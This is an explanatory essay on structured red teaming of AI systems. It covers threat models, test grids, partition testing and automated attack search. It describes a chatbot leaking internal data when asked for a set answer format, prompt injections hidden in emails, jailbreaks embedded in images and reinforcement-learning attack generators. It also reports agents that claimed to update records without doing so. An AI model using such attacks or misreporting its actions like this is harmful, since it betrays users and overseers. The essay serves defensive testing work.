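# Structured adversarial testing for finding failures in AI systems

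## What adversarial testing is and what makes it structured

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail so that its owners learn about its weaknesses before those weaknesses cause harm. Most people who work on AI call it red teaming. The tester acts like someone who wants the system to misbehave, and reports which attempts succeed.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an exercise in which testers from the security company Quarkslab attacked a client's customer-support chatbot. In their first 129 attempts, the testers asked the chatbot, under various disguises, to talk about itself, and every attempt failed. They then switched to a different class of request, which dictated the form of the answer and did not ask for secrets. Attempt 130 also failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak. The testers eventually extracted the layout of the chatbot's internal components,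 the output of its safety classifier and procedures that the client had written for its own support staff.

Each of those leaks was a failure, meaning one instance of unacceptable behaviour. Together they made up a single failure mode, a kind of failure with a common cause. The cause here was that the chatbot's guard instructions dealt with what the user asked, and nothing checked the chatbot's output. The client needed to know the cause far more than any one leak, because El Yadini's remedy, an output filter, addresses all of them.

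A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed list of inputs that developers run on one model after another to compare scores. A benchmark made up of direct questions about the chatbot's internals would have recorded only refusals and given it a perfect score. Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already defined, whereas red teaming takes much more human effort and can find new ones. Developers can then add those harms to the next benchmark.

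CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The chance that testing has missed a failure is called the residual risk, and it never reaches zero.

The term is not precisely defined. Microsoft's team also plays users who mean no harm, such as a person in distress looking for advice, because a system can fail badly without being attacked. Some practitioners conclude that red teaming need not be adversarial at all. The more common usage treats red teaming and adversarial testing as the same thing. It still covers most of what the distressed-user tests do, since the tester is looking for a failure even when playing a user who means no harm.

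### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. In Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which a red team represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

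People in the field still cite Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise the US Defense Department held in June 1997. An NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. Working from declassified documents, Martelle (2018) reports in *Eligible Receiver 97* that the team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available online, and got far enough into the department's networks to seriously degrade military command and control. The team's chief targeting officer recalled having the defenders on the run by the third day, after using about 30% of what the attackers had available. The exercise also exposed organisational problems. A Marine Corps general noted how hard it was to tell a crime from a directed attack, and so to decide whether the military or law enforcement should respond. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command, a forerunner of today's US Cyber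 Command.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system in order to report its weaknesses, usually with the defenders' knowledge. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, which at first mostly looked for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool classifiers. Interest in AI red teaming widened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

An early large effort to test language models with human attackers slightly predates that. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks on models built by Anthropic, the AI company where they worked. In each conversation, usually one to four turns long, a worker tried to get the assistant to produce something harmful. The instructions listed a few example topics and otherwise let workers choose what to try. At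 every turn, workers saw two candidate replies and picked the worse one, which gave them two chances to find a failure and gave the researchers training data. Afterward, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 without knowing which model they had attacked.

The models came in three sizes and four kinds:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
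- a filtered version, which generated 16 replies and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful;
- a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce replies that score well on a model of human preferences.

The main finding was that the RLHF models became harder to break as they got larger, while the other three kinds showed no trend with size. The filtered models were the hardest to break overall, though often because they were evasive. The RLHF trend calls for some caution because it appears in the scoring model's harm scores, and developers had trained the RLHF models to do well on those same scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

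A less famous result from the same experiment better shows why testers use human attackers. The helpful-honest-harmless prompt had reduced toxic output in the group's earlier work, which used static test sets, but it made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers.

The dataset had large gaps despite containing nearly 39,000 attacks. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although their training data included code. When Ganguli and colleagues informally tested the models themselves, they found a successful class of role-play attacks that was missing from the dataset.

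Adversarial testing has already been done at large scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time (in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip) to search automatically for jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models, alongside human and external testers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

### What the structure consists of

Majumdar and colleagues include "structured testing" in a working definition of AI red teaming. But participants in a CSET workshop on AI testing acknowledged that the field had no best practices for doing it, so "structured" needs defining. Testing is structured when the testers declare a scope, divide up the space of possible failures, allocate a budget across the divisions, set rules for scoring, and keep full records. In ad hoc testing, people try whatever occurs to them without settling any of this beforehand.

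The scope normally starts from a threat model, which states who might cause a failure, what access and resources they have, and what harm would follow. A team that tests only for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, learns very little about prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone else turns the model against the user's wishes by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the model reads.

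Dividing up the space lets testers state coverage, the share of the planned categories or regions that testing has reached. To score the results, a judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each output counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, for which testers obtained a failure under the stated rule. Counting by attempts can give a very different rate from counting by goals. When the Quarkslab team got its first leak, it had succeeded in one of 131 attempts, or under 1%. Counted by goals, the team eventually obtained the internal documents but never the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

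By this standard, Ganguli and colleagues ran a half-structured exercise. They had a scoring scale and excellent records, but they sorted the attacks into types only afterwards. They did this deliberately to encourage creativity, and wrote that it was unclear how to balance creativity with structure. Published practice has since moved towards more planning. For example, OWASP, a non-profit that issues software-security guidance, now has a red-teaming manual with eight phases.

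Adversarial testing can be structured without being automated. In a pilot, the US standards agency NIST (2025) had human testers attack AI applications in three scenarios, each with written rules about what the application must withhold and what it must provide. In one scenario, the testers tried to extract plot spoilers for television series, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Annotators then judged whether the application had broken its rules. The testers improvised their attacks by hand, but NIST had fixed the scenarios and rules before testing began. It worked out only after the testing how the annotators' answers would feed into its overall scores.

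Three other distinctions get tangled up with this one.

Tests can be **scripted or exploratory**, depending on when people design them. Testers write scripted cases in advance, but base each exploratory test on the result of the last one. NIST used both approaches in the same scenarios. One stage used a prewritten list of prompts. In another, red teamers improvised attacks, then answered a questionnaire about whether they had come with a strategy and whether they had needed to change it.

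Testing can be **manual or automated**, and either kind can be scripted or unscripted. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers wrote their prompts beforehand, ran each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, in which a model explores without human involvement by writing prompt injections, receiving a reward for those that succeed and adjusting its output accordingly. Many exercises combine manual and automated work. The Quarkslab testers let a tool send long series of prompts, then replayed the promising ones by hand until they could reproduce the result.

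**Static or adaptive** describes whether an attack changes in response to its target. A static attack stays the same, while testers (or their programs) revise an adaptive attack to suit the particular system and defence. Automated attacks can be of either kind. He et al. ran both against AI agents that they had hardened. Prewritten injections almost never worked, while search programs that kept rewriting the injection in response to the agent's behaviour succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. (The 40 tasks were known weak spots, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the difference is in the expected direction.) An attack can also change category. If a tester finds an attack by freely exploring one model and then runs it unaltered on another, it is a static test of the second model.

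He and colleagues point out a further ambiguity in the word "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers tend to use it for an attacker who knows what the defence is, while security specialists tend to use it for one who refines the attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. A defence that stops one kind of attacker may not stop the other.

### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

One of Microsoft's operations found a conventional security vulnerability in an AI product that processed video. The product relied on an outdated component, which let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that testers can usually reproduce conventional vulnerabilities, explain them and grade their severity without much disagreement.

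Failures of the model itself are harder to test for, partly because its outputs vary between runs. El Yadini notes that the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on another, so a single attempt proves little. Even 50 runs can miss a failure. If it occurs in 2% of runs, independently each time, there is about a 36% chance that it won't appear in any of the 50.

Testers also lack a full specification to test against. An accounting program has right answers, but nobody has written out everything a chatbot must never say. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined and let the crowdworkers decide. When reviewers later reread a sample of the transcripts, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair. NIST avoided the problem by choosing narrow rules, which made its testing somewhat less realistic.

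The inputs are also open-ended. A user can type anything, in any language, over many turns, and newer models accept images and sound. Microsoft's testers found that one model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions were inside an image. An ordinary web form also has more possible inputs than anyone could try, but its code shows which ones it treats alike. Testers have no comparable way to see which inputs a language model treats alike.

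Finally, a flaw in a model cannot be fixed by correcting a single line of code. Prompt injection, for example, is possible because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the available defences can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. A developer can retrain the model, but retraining changes a vast number of parameters at once, so the developer has to test again to find out what else has changed. Some failures can be fixed with ordinary repairs to the code around the model, as the chatbot's leaks were.

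### Two questions, and three meanings of "faster"

People who pay for adversarial testing want to know whether structured testing finds failures faster than ad hoc testing, and whether attacking a system helps to defend it. On the second question, CSET's position is that red teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. Developers who retrain their models on every successful attack are betting that adding this step will improve security.

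How quickly a method finds failures depends on what is counted. The simplest measure is failures per hour, but it is easy to inflate. Some of Ganguli's crowdworkers, whose pay depended on how many tasks they finished, wrote a fill-in-the-blank template and ran through the variations. Programs do the same on a larger scale. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a comparison by He and colleagues in which two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks on 560 practice tasks. He and colleagues found that both programs kept rewording a few strategies, and that in most of their comparisons the model retrained on the larger set of attacks was easier to hijack than the one retrained on the smaller set.

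The number of failure modes found per hour is closer to what a defender needs, since repairs address causes. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to decide when two failures share a cause, and how strictly they decide can change which method scores best.

The remaining measure is the time to the first severe failure. Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have found universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests,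 according to the technology news site The Decoder.

AISI compares models by how long testers take to find the first severe failure, which works if the testers are about equally skilled each time. Comparing testing methods requires keeping the system and the threshold for "severe" fixed while varying the method. A fair comparison also needs many testers or many runs for each method, because one lucky guess can decide which method finds a failure first in a single trial.

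## Dividing up the space of possible failures

Suppose an airline wants to test a support assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. If the team plans its tests instead of improvising, it has to decide who might cause a failure, which harms matter, which methods of attack to try, how many attempts to make for each combination, and who tests what.

### From threat model to test plan

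Testers define the threat model first because it determines whose role they will play. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can type anything into the chat but can't see the assistant's instructions. A stranger may have no access to the chat but can send an email that the assistant will read. An employee can edit the documents the assistant consults. A passenger with a heart condition, who means no harm, may ask whether it is safe to fly and get a dangerous answer.

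Next the team lists the harms. Most teams can start from the company's content policy or a published list of risks. Published lists go out of date, though. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. The term refers to an AI system with more freedom to act than its job requires. An airline that ranked its tests by the previous list would probably have run too few on the refund button.

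The team then makes a grid with one cell for each combination of harm, kind of user and method. Five harms, four kinds of user and six methods give 120 cells. One cell might be "a stranger gets an unauthorised refund by hiding instructions in an email". Some combinations make no sense. For example, the passenger with the heart condition has no reason to hide instructions. It helps to write down why each of those cells is empty, so that someone reading the grid six months later can tell the cell was ruled out and not forgotten.

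Assigning cells by expertise helps testers catch failures, since a doctor will recognise dangerous medical advice that a security engineer would miss. But if specialists test only their own cells, a high failure count could be due to either a weak spot in the system or an unusually good tester. Rotating some testers through unfamiliar cells helps separate the two explanations, but those testers will have less relevant expertise.

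On a fixed budget, a larger grid leaves fewer attempts for each cell. Suppose 100 of the airline's cells remain and the team can run 2,000 attempts, or 20 per cell. If a failure occurs in 2% of attempts in a given cell, 20 attempts have about a one-in-three chance of producing it. Adding a fourth dimension, the customer's language, with three values would expand the grid to 300 cells with six or seven attempts each, and the chance would drop to about one in eight. So it rarely makes sense to test every cell equally. A team would normally give more attempts to severe harms and to cells where it expects trouble, and reserve some to follow up on what it finds during testing.

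In the process that the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends, a team allocates its budget and contracts any outside testers in the first stage, and develops its risk and attack scenarios in the second. The team therefore sets its budget before it knows how many cells it has, and if the budget can't cover them all, it will have to merge or drop some.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), an AI-security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when the draft went out for public comment in July.

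The first three phases produce the test plan. In planning, the team agrees on objectives, the mix of skills it needs and the rules of engagement. In reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target, for example by inferring which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. They then map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with the data flows and the guardrails. Finally, they match known lists of threats to this map. At the airline, pairing the email inbox (an entry point) with prompt injection (a listed threat) would give one cell. A team that works from a list of harms alone, without tracing the data flows, may not notice that the assistant also opens attachments.

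The next three phases examine the cells where an attack works. Testers carry out the attacks, check whether a compromise can outlast a single chat by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and measure what data it exposed and how far the damage could spread. An instruction that stays in the assistant's memory and affects every later customer is much worse than one improper refund. The last two phases cover scoring, reporting and repairs.

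### STAR: instructions assembled from parameters

Testers with a free hand tend to return to familiar topics and to attacks that have already worked. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to steer them by having a program assemble the instructions for each conversation. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used a template with up to five parameters:

- the rule that the tester should get the model to break, from a content-safety policy;
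- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high);
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
- a topic, which testers could choose for themselves but had to settle before starting;
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

In January 2024, 225 testers spent 1,614 hours producing 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. The conversations averaged about 16 turns and just under 12 minutes. The researchers paid by the hour, so testers had no reason to rush the way some of Ganguli's crowdworkers did.

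To examine coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with three other sets: the attacks Ganguli and colleagues had collected, attacks from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sampled up to 4,000 from each set and used a program to group them by meaning into 20 clusters.

The cluster counts support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim of improved coverage. STAR's three largest clusters hold 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Ganguli's attacks and 43% for DEF CON's, so the STAR testers did not range more widely. They did concentrate on gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, as the researchers wanted. The open-ended exercises were also concentrated, but on subjects their organisers had not singled out, such as help with crimes, sexual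 fiction and personal data. STAR's fuller instructions gave the researchers control over the target and, judging by eye, did not make the testing narrower than an open-ended exercise. This comparison is loose, because testers in the three exercises attacked different models at different times.

Crossing the parameters showed that combinations of race and gender affected how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes. Separate lists would have missed this, because the model was not significantly more likely to produce such material about any one race or any one gender. Exploratory tests suggested that it produced more of it about some groups of non-white women.

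Crossing also makes better use of a limited number of conversations, because each one counts towards several comparisons. The airline may have only 20 attempts in each cell, but if it pools the cells by type of user, each of its four types gets roughly 500. Having few attempts per cell is a problem mainly when a failure depends on a particular combination. Weidinger and colleagues note that to measure every combination of two parameters reliably, the number of conversations has to grow with the product of the number of values each parameter has, which is why they limited the number of demographic groups.

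The study also tested whether it helps to match testers to topics. People from the targeted group carried out about half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders did the rest. The insiders got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and the outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Matching mattered more for judges. Those from the targeted group found a violation in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for other judges. (The paper's text gives 30% for the second figure, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) When the rules were analysed separately, only the hate-speech rule showed a significant gap between the two groups of judges. A team with few people from the relevant group therefore has reason to use them as judges first, at least for harms of this kind. The study did not make the same comparison for medical knowledge, where professionals did the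 judging.

STAR can give testers only as many instructions as they can keep in mind. Weidinger and colleagues add that fixed instructions may hinder specialists, who might do better to treat them as starting points. For future work, they proposed controlled comparisons of methods and a hybrid in which programs cover the grid while people choose the risk areas and handle edge cases. OWASP's manual now applies a related idea to whole systems by combining entry points with threats, whereas STAR combined rules with uses and groups.

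### When dividing the inputs beats random sampling

Software engineers were debating the value of dividing up the space being tested decades before adversarial testing of chatbots began. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into regions that don't overlap and picks test cases from each. In random testing, the tester picks them at random from all possible inputs. One textbook of the late 1970s called random testing probably the poorest method, while another recommended it for a program's final tests.

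Duran and Ntafos (1984) used simulations to compare partition testing with random testing. With the same number of tests, partition testing detected faults only slightly more often, which surprised many of their colleagues. Random testing can therefore take less effort per fault found if dividing the inputs into regions takes much work.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and got much the same result. They explain that a partition can be no better than the information behind it. Ideally, all the inputs in a region would either succeed or fail together, making one test per region enough. But drawing such regions requires knowing where the failures are. They compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

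In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) worked out mathematically when partitioning does better than random testing and when it does worse. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, 10 of which cause failures, and a tester can run 20 tests, each on an input drawn independently at random. One test misses with probability 0.99, so all 20 miss with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Random testing therefore finds at least one failure about 18% of the time.

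Now the tester splits the inputs into a region of 900 and a region of 100 and runs ten tests in each. If all ten failures lie in the small region, one in ten of its inputs fails, and the chance of finding a failure rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If they all lie in the large region, only one in 90 of its inputs fails. The ten tests in the small region then can't find a failure, and the chance falls to 1 − (89/90)^10, or about 11%.

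| How the tester spends 20 tests | All failures in the region of 100 | All failures in the region of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| At random over all inputs | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Ten in each region | 65.1% | 10.6% |
| In proportion to size (2 and 18) | 19.0% | 18.2% |

The last row is the cautious choice. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews proofs that, under certain conditions, allocating tests in proportion to each region's size is the only form of partition testing that does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are. Weyuker and Jeng had already proved the special case where all regions are the same size and get the same number of tests.

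Proportional allocation is safe but gains very little, less than one percentage point here. To gain much more, the tester has to bet on a region. If all the failures sit together in one region or the other, the ten-and-ten split beats random testing on average when the tester has reason to think there is more than about a 14% chance that they are in the small region. That is only slightly above the 10% of inputs the region holds, so a fairly weak hunch is enough.

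But the map has to be quick to draw as well as informative. When the map is correct, the split reaches 65% with 20 tests, while a random tester would need about 105. A correct map therefore saves about 85 tests in this example, and a tester who could have run more than 85 in the time it took to draw the map would have done better testing at random. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* discusses the same trade-off for software tools that analyse a program before testing it, since better analysis makes each test more effective but leaves less time for testing. Planning is easier to justify when each attempt takes a person 12 minutes than when a program can make thousands overnight.

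Some statisticians thought the critics had overstated their case. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes several of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing and discusses borrowing methods from experimental design. STAR later did something similar by combining parameter values at random.

Weyuker and Jeng also suggest a method that doesn't require knowing where the failures are. If a tester plans to run several tests in one region, dividing it into that many equal pieces and running one test in each never lowers the chance of finding a failure. For the airline, this roughly means spreading the 20 attempts in a cell over 20 different situations instead of letting the tester pick situations haphazardly.

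Not all of this applies to language models. Nobody can count the messages a person might send to a chatbot, so a team can only guess the sizes of the regions. It could allocate tests by each region's expected share of real traffic, but that suits testing to gain confidence in a system, which has to resemble everyday use. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish this from testing to find failures, which calls for unusual inputs. A catastrophic failure may be so rare in everyday use that people discover it too late. Hamlet and Taylor consider partition testing the only option for such failures, since a tester can construct a region specifically to look for them.

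Ad hoc testing also differs from random testing, because random draws spread across the inputs while people concentrate on a few areas. But an experienced tester who ignores the official plan is usually following an unwritten one, which may be better. So the theory can't establish that structured testing beats ad hoc testing. It does show that a plan helps when it contains real information about where failures are likely, and that confidently following a plan based on bad information can be worse than having no plan.

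### Who draws the map

Developers usually decide how to divide up the space of possible failures. CSET notes that a company organising a red-teaming exercise makes predictions about its model's effects on the world, and those predictions shape who joins the team and which scenarios it tests. This can lead to blind spots and to testers whose expertise doesn't fit the goals of the exercise. Most exercises also cover a single model in isolation, which at the airline would leave out the refund system and the inbox.

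Shared lists of threats also reflect what their contributors have studied. For example, NeuralTrust reports that one of its own jailbreak techniques appears in the appendix to OWASP's manual. This isn't improper, but a threat that no contributor has studied is unlikely to get an entry.

The STAR comparison suggests how much a map can omit. Of the conversations that real users had flagged, 44% fell into two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and image analysis. Fewer than 2% of the conversations in each of the three red-teaming exercises fell into those clusters. Some of the flagged conversations may simply have been unhelpful answers, and STAR's testers couldn't upload files as real users can. Even so, three separate exercises barely touched a large share of what users flagged. A team's coverage figure would not reveal this gap, because it counts only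 the categories the team planned.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examines who decides which possible failures to consider. The researchers, from the Data & Society Research Institute and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises consist of prompting a finished model. This leaves out the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it, although red teaming in other fields often exposes organisational gaps, as Eligible Receiver did. Members of the public who take part evaluate finished systems and have no direct say in those still in development.

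Singh and colleagues want the public involved much earlier and in more roles. This would probably bring in harms that developers overlook. Those harms would add rows to the grid, and without a larger budget, each new row leaves fewer attempts for the others. A public process would therefore have to set priorities as well as collect concerns, and people who agree that a harm belongs in the grid may still disagree about what to test less to make room for it.

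Microsoft has begun to bring in outsiders through an External Red Team Alliance, which the founder of its AI red team, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, announced in July 2026. Microsoft says the team started out with cybersecurity experts. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) argues that finding many of the highest-risk failures requires specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully replicate. STAR had the same limitation because all its testers lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English.

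Through the alliance, Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-teaming operations directly. The gifts are small. Pistorius (2026) puts the University of Washington's at $25,000, and NYU received the same amount (NYU, 2026). If the other 16 gifts match, all 18 would total $450,000.

Specialists in the network can test languages and subjects that Microsoft already knows it covers badly. The university labs are more likely to find harms that Microsoft hasn't thought of, because the gifts come without conditions and the labs choose their own questions. This also means that the labs don't have to test Microsoft products.

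## How the search for failures works

Even with a plan to look for refunds obtained by email, the airline's testers still have to find an email that works. Testers do this by repeating four steps: they propose an input, observe what the system does, score the result, and decide whether to keep or change the approach. The Quarkslab testers followed this loop by hand when they switched to a different class of request. Programs that generate thousands of attacks follow the same loop with less human involvement.

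### What each step needs

Testers need a source of variety when they propose inputs. A tester who keeps rewording one idea can repeat the loop hundreds of times without learning much.

A tester has to see what the system did as well as what it wrote. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a method in which experts write the scenarios and scoring rules in advance, and a model then runs each test over 50 turns. Bousetouane, who works at the company behind the testing tool, found agents that reported updating a record without calling the tool that updates it. Their replies looked helpful, and the failure was visible only in the log of their actions.

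A judge scores each attempt to make the system fail. Judges make errors, but even an accurate one can provide too little information to guide the search. If it reports only whether an attempt succeeded, a tester whose first 100 attempts all fail can't tell which came closest. With a graded score, the tester can identify the closest attempts and refine them.

The last step needs a record of what has failed and a rule for when to give up. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests agents that work through a computer's command line. When an agent refuses a task, the testing program can reword it, split it up, lead up to it gradually or replan the remaining steps. Five of the six models took about four or five turns per task on average and never more than nine. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 19.7 on average and as many as 38. A ten-turn limit would not have affected the other five models, but it would have cut short more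 than a third of the tests on Haiku.

### Five ways to choose the next input

Automated methods differ mainly in how much they use past results. Fixed templates don't use them. A program fills the blanks in a prewritten sentence with different names, products or requests. These tests are easy to run and to repeat on the next version of a system, but they can only find failures that the template's writer roughly anticipated.

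**Random variation** makes random changes to existing inputs, such as replacing words or changing their order. Software testers call a similar technique fuzzing. The method can find failures that no one anticipated, but it wastes many attempts because most random changes to a sentence either garble it or leave its meaning unchanged.

**Evolutionary search** adds selection. The program keeps a population of inputs, alters or combines them, and uses the highest scorers as parents for the next generation. One search by He and colleagues ran for 31 generations of eight candidates, or 248 attempts per task. *T-MAP* (2026), one of several recent systems of this kind, applies the idea to agents and has a judge score the whole sequence of tool calls that a prompt sets off. The drawback is that the program has to start a new search for every task.

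**Reinforcement learning** spreads that cost by training a tester model that can then attack many tasks. In the version that Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studies, the tester writes 16 attacks for each harmful request. Each attack then gets a weight:

weight = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes text like the successes more likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the tester learns nothing from them.

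Finally, **a language model can act as the tester** without any retraining. It reads the target's reply, works out what went wrong and writes another attempt. The reply provides far more information than a score, since a refusal often indicates what triggered it. The methods can also be combined, as in the evolutionary search above, which used a language model to rewrite its candidates.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of testing one language model with another. One model wrote questions, a large chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Without any examples to work from, the first model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Showing it questions that had already drawn such replies raised the rate with little loss of variety.

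Reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, because the tester had settled on one successful pattern. Training already included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and when Perez and colleagues strengthened it, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers. However, 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model-written ones.

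### Why a search rewarded only for success narrows

The program collapses onto one word because the reward is the same for the hundredth use of a trick as for the first. Suppose one approach works 30% of the time and another 20%, and a program starts by using them equally often. If it then uses each in proportion to its successes in the previous round, the ratio of the first approach to the second grows by 50% each round. After ten rounds, the first makes up 98% of attempts. The second still works 20% of the time, but the defenders see almost no examples of it.

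Tava looked for the source of the narrowing by training a tester under three conditions. After 24 rounds, the variety among attacks on the same request had fallen to 55% of its starting level against a target that also learned from the attacks, 52% against a target that never changed, and 71% against a learning target when the tester's own learning rate was halved. Against the unchanging target, 80–92% of attacks came to start with the same four words. The tester had largely abandoned other openings, although attacks that used them still succeeded 47% of the time late in training, compared with 60% for those with the common opening.

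The variety of attacks fell sooner against a target that never changed than against one that learned. By round 12, it was at 50% of its starting level against the fixed target and 89% against the learning target. This makes the reward a more likely cause of the narrowing than the target learning to block every approach but one. However, Tava ran each condition only once, and part of the decline reflects attacks getting longer.

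Rewarding a tester for varied wording doesn't make it vary its strategy. He and colleagues report that when RL-Hammer's developers tried this, the tester changed the capitalisation or added irrelevant sentences but kept the same strategy. A team could easily miss this. In Tava's figures, a measure based on shared three-word phrases hardly changed during training, even as the attacks became much more alike in meaning.

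*PISmith* (2026) argues that the penalty Perez and colleagues used encourages variety but also ties the tester to a general-purpose model with little knowledge of attacks. PISmith therefore replaces the penalty with a bonus for unpredictable text. But He and colleagues note that this bonus shrinks once attacks succeed often enough, which reduces exploration just when the tester has found an attack to repeat.

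### Rewarding novelty

A better reward multiplies success by novelty:

score = success × novelty

Success is 1 or 0. A simple choice for novelty is 1/k for the kth success from the same failure mode, so the first counts fully, the second half and the third a third. The program multiplies the two terms because, if it added them, a tester could earn points for bizarre inputs that never cause a failure.

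Two testers might each make 100 attempts, with the first getting 80 successes from two failure modes and the second getting 30 successes from 12.

| | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 | 30 |
| Failure modes | 2 | 12 |
| Success × novelty, summed | 8.6 | 20.0 |

The last row assumes that each tester's successes are spread as evenly as possible over the failure modes. The first tester has a much higher attack success rate, but the second does better on this score. The score ignores severity, so it can mislead if the first tester's two failure modes are much more severe than the second's.

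This measure also depends on how the successes are sorted into types. If someone divided the first tester's 80 successes into 20 narrow types, that tester would score higher on this measure too.

He and colleagues use a version of the score that doesn't rely on a fixed list of failure modes. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and a program condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. Another model rates how fully the known strategies explain each new success, from 0 to 1. The reward is success × (1 − that rating). A successful attack rated 0.75 receives a reward of 0.25, and a complete repeat receives none. The program rebuilds the dictionary during testing but keeps the old entries, so the tester can't gain reward by returning to an earlier trick.

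To check whether this broadened the search, the researchers measured how well each tester's dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks. Scores for the dictionaries built from RL-Hammer's attacks levelled off at about 0.20 on one target model and 0.35 on another. With the novelty reward, scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. This is weaker evidence than a count by independent people, because language models wrote the descriptions and did the rating, and the tester had trained on the same kind of rating.

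A program can also rate two attacks that use the same trick as very different merely because their requested content differs. *CoFiBreak* (2026) therefore uses a reward that compares strategies first and finer details of content afterwards. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method, for about $24 per training run. But it sorts attacks using a fixed list of strategies, so it can't reward new strategies that aren't on the list.

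Evolutionary methods can protect variety through their structure instead of their reward. An algorithm called MAP-Elites divides the search into a grid, for example by risk category and style of attack, and keeps the best attack in each cell. A new attack competes only with the current occupant of its own cell, so one very successful trick can't displace everything else. This is close to the airline's test grid, and it shares the weakness that it preserves variety only along the dimensions somebody chose. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* instead lets groups, or "species", form from the similarity of the prompts themselves. (*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) borrows the idea from biology.)

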